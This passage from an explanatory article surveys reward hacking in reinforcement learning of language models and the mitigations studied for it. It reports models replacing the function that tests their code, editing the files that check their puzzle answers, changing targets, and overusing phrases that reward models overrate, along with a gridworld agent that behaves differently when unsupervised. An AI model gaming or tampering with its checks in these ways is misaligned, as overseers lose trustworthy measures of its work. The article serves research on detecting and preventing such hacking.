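An entropy bonus encourages variety in single tokens, but to take the detour the model must follow one plan for several moves. Most of what the model writes at each step is reasoning, so much of the added variety goes into different wordings of the same decision. Even variety in the moves has little effect if each move varies independently. The model has to move right three times in a row to reach the far corner, where finishing the detour takes no longer than turning back. If it moves right instead of towards the shortcut one time in ten, it reaches the corner in about one attempt in 1,000. If it chose between the two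 whole routes with the same odds, it would take the detour in one attempt in ten.

Telling the model the designers' aim helped more than any of these. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct, a large model they did not train, to complete laps in Boat Race, its hidden performance rose from −9 to 22. The instruction specified which of two equally rewarded behaviours people wanted, which a request to explore can't do. But if they had then trained the model on the same reward, nothing in the reward would have kept it driving laps.

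None of these runs varied the small KL penalty or any other safety restriction, so they can't show whether a restriction contributed to the lock-in. A much stronger penalty might have prevented the gaming, but it would also have held the models close to a starting policy that could barely play.

### Correcting the reward

Small changes to the rules would remove both reward errors. In Boat Race, the designers could deduct 3 points whenever the agent steps back off an arrow tile. Fifty steps of going back and forth would then earn −50, while laps would still earn 25. In Absent Supervisor, they could stop showing the agent whether the supervisor is present. In every episode, the agent could then expect to earn 32 from the shortcut and 41 from the detour. Leike and colleagues suggest random inspections of this kind. With a penalty of 30, the detour becomes the better choice once inspections cover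 more than a fifth of episodes.

Real tasks seldom have rules this simple, so researchers have tried to detect gaming during training and change the reward for those responses. *Steering RL Training*, a December 2025 report on a project advised by Neel Nanda and Josh Engels, tested this on a 4-billion-parameter model learning to solve programming problems. A loophole let the model replace the function that tested its answers. Before training, it tried this in 0.09 per cent of responses. At 256 responses per training step, that is about one attempt every four steps, which was enough for training to reinforce the behaviour. The model was exploiting the loophole regularly after 80 to 100 steps, and by the end of training it did so in about 79 per cent of its answers to new problems.

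The researchers then used perfect labels to identify every hacked response. Penalising those responses reduced the rate of hacking to about zero, and leaving them out of training reduced it to 0.9 per cent. In both cases, the model became better at programming than one trained without the loophole.

Leaving a hacked response out of the training data stops training from rewarding it but doesn't make it less likely. Some responses that replaced the test function also contained a correct solution, so they stayed in the data. The habit of replacing the function therefore kept becoming more common, and full hacking slowly increased with it. A penalty gives hacked responses a negative advantage, which directly reduces the habit.

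Designers rarely have perfect labels. With labels that were right 90 per cent of the time, penalties failed in one of the three runs, and the average hacking rate was 15 per cent. *Steering RL Training* also tested prompts that presented the hack as acceptable during training, to discourage the model from carrying it over to normal use. These prompts worked in some runs and failed almost completely in others.

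*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), a follow-up with ten runs per condition, found that penalties from imperfect detectors often fail and that including easier problems reduces hacking. Easier problems probably help because honest attempts earn some reward before the model comes to rely on the loophole.

Other recent methods adjust the reward or the advantage less bluntly. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) uses signals from inside the network to estimate how strongly a response relies on a shortcut, then reduces that response's advantage accordingly before each update. This suppressed hacking in programming tasks. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) reports that reward shaping based on such signals kept hacking low in all three runs and was more reliable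 than direct penalties.

### Acting before the habit spreads

Correcting the reward late may have little effect. Suppose the model by then makes an honest attempt only once in 1,000 responses, and GRPO compares 16 responses at a time. Only about 1.6 per cent of groups will contain an honest attempt. In the rest, every response hacks the reward and receives the same penalty, so every advantage is still zero. The corrected reward can reinforce honest behaviour only if the model still explores enough to try it.

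The habit can begin before reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles that required combining given numbers to reach a target. A model could solve the puzzle honestly or edit the files that defined and checked it. Only two of the eight models that the researchers trained directly on the flawed check learned to cheat.

They then trained the other models to imitate about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model. The researchers had kept every solution that passed the check, including the roughly 1.2 per cent that involved cheating. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B began cheating early in reinforcement learning and ended up cheating on 96 per cent of problems, although it had not cheated without the examples. Llama-3.1-8B still almost never cheated, so susceptibility varies between models. In a further test, models generally began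 cheating sooner when more of the 2,000 examples involved cheating.

The examples also seem to have determined how the model cheated. Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the checking file, as in some of the examples. A smaller model that discovered cheating by itself changed the target number instead.

*SimHack* (2026) tries to predict, before the main training run, when at least half of the model's responses will be hacked. It bases its predictions on samples of the model's behaviour and a few earlier training runs. With a reliable forecast, designers would know how long they have to repair the reward.

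In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) repair the reward during training. They trained a model to reply to counselling patients, and separately to write stories, using reward models based on human preferences. Every five steps, a second language model reads 32 responses, looks for repeated patterns that the reward model seems to overrate, and may add one penalty to a list. A judge then subtracts half a point for each listed pattern it finds in a response. A penalty leaves the list once its pattern stops appearing.

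Baldo and colleagues used outside benchmarks to estimate hidden performance. The table gives average scores late in training.

| Task | Reward model alone | With evolving penalties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counselling, reward model's score | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Counselling, benchmark | 3.39 | 3.84 |
| Stories, reward model's score | 12.19 | 10.93 |
| Stories, benchmark | 56.0 | 60.8 |

With the reward model alone, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 per cent, and nearly every story came to include the word "galactic". With evolving penalties, the "Okay" habit grew just as fast until a penalty targeted it. Some rarer patterns disappeared within a few steps of being penalised, while the most common ones persisted at a low rate until the end. This suggests that early penalties work better, although the common patterns may have been harder to avoid.

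Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model itself on about 15,000 comparisons that marked the known tricks as worse. The policy still learned to game the new version, mostly with different tricks. A single correction may therefore not last, and the evolving penalties can't act against a trick until it has appeared in the responses.

Restricting the training updates can delay reward hacking. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that updates change direction much more in runs that hack the reward than in clean runs. They confined updates to directions taken from a clean reference, which delayed the use of shortcuts in mathematics problems and better preserved performance. The method needs a clean reference, and a run that already contained the hack would be a poor one.
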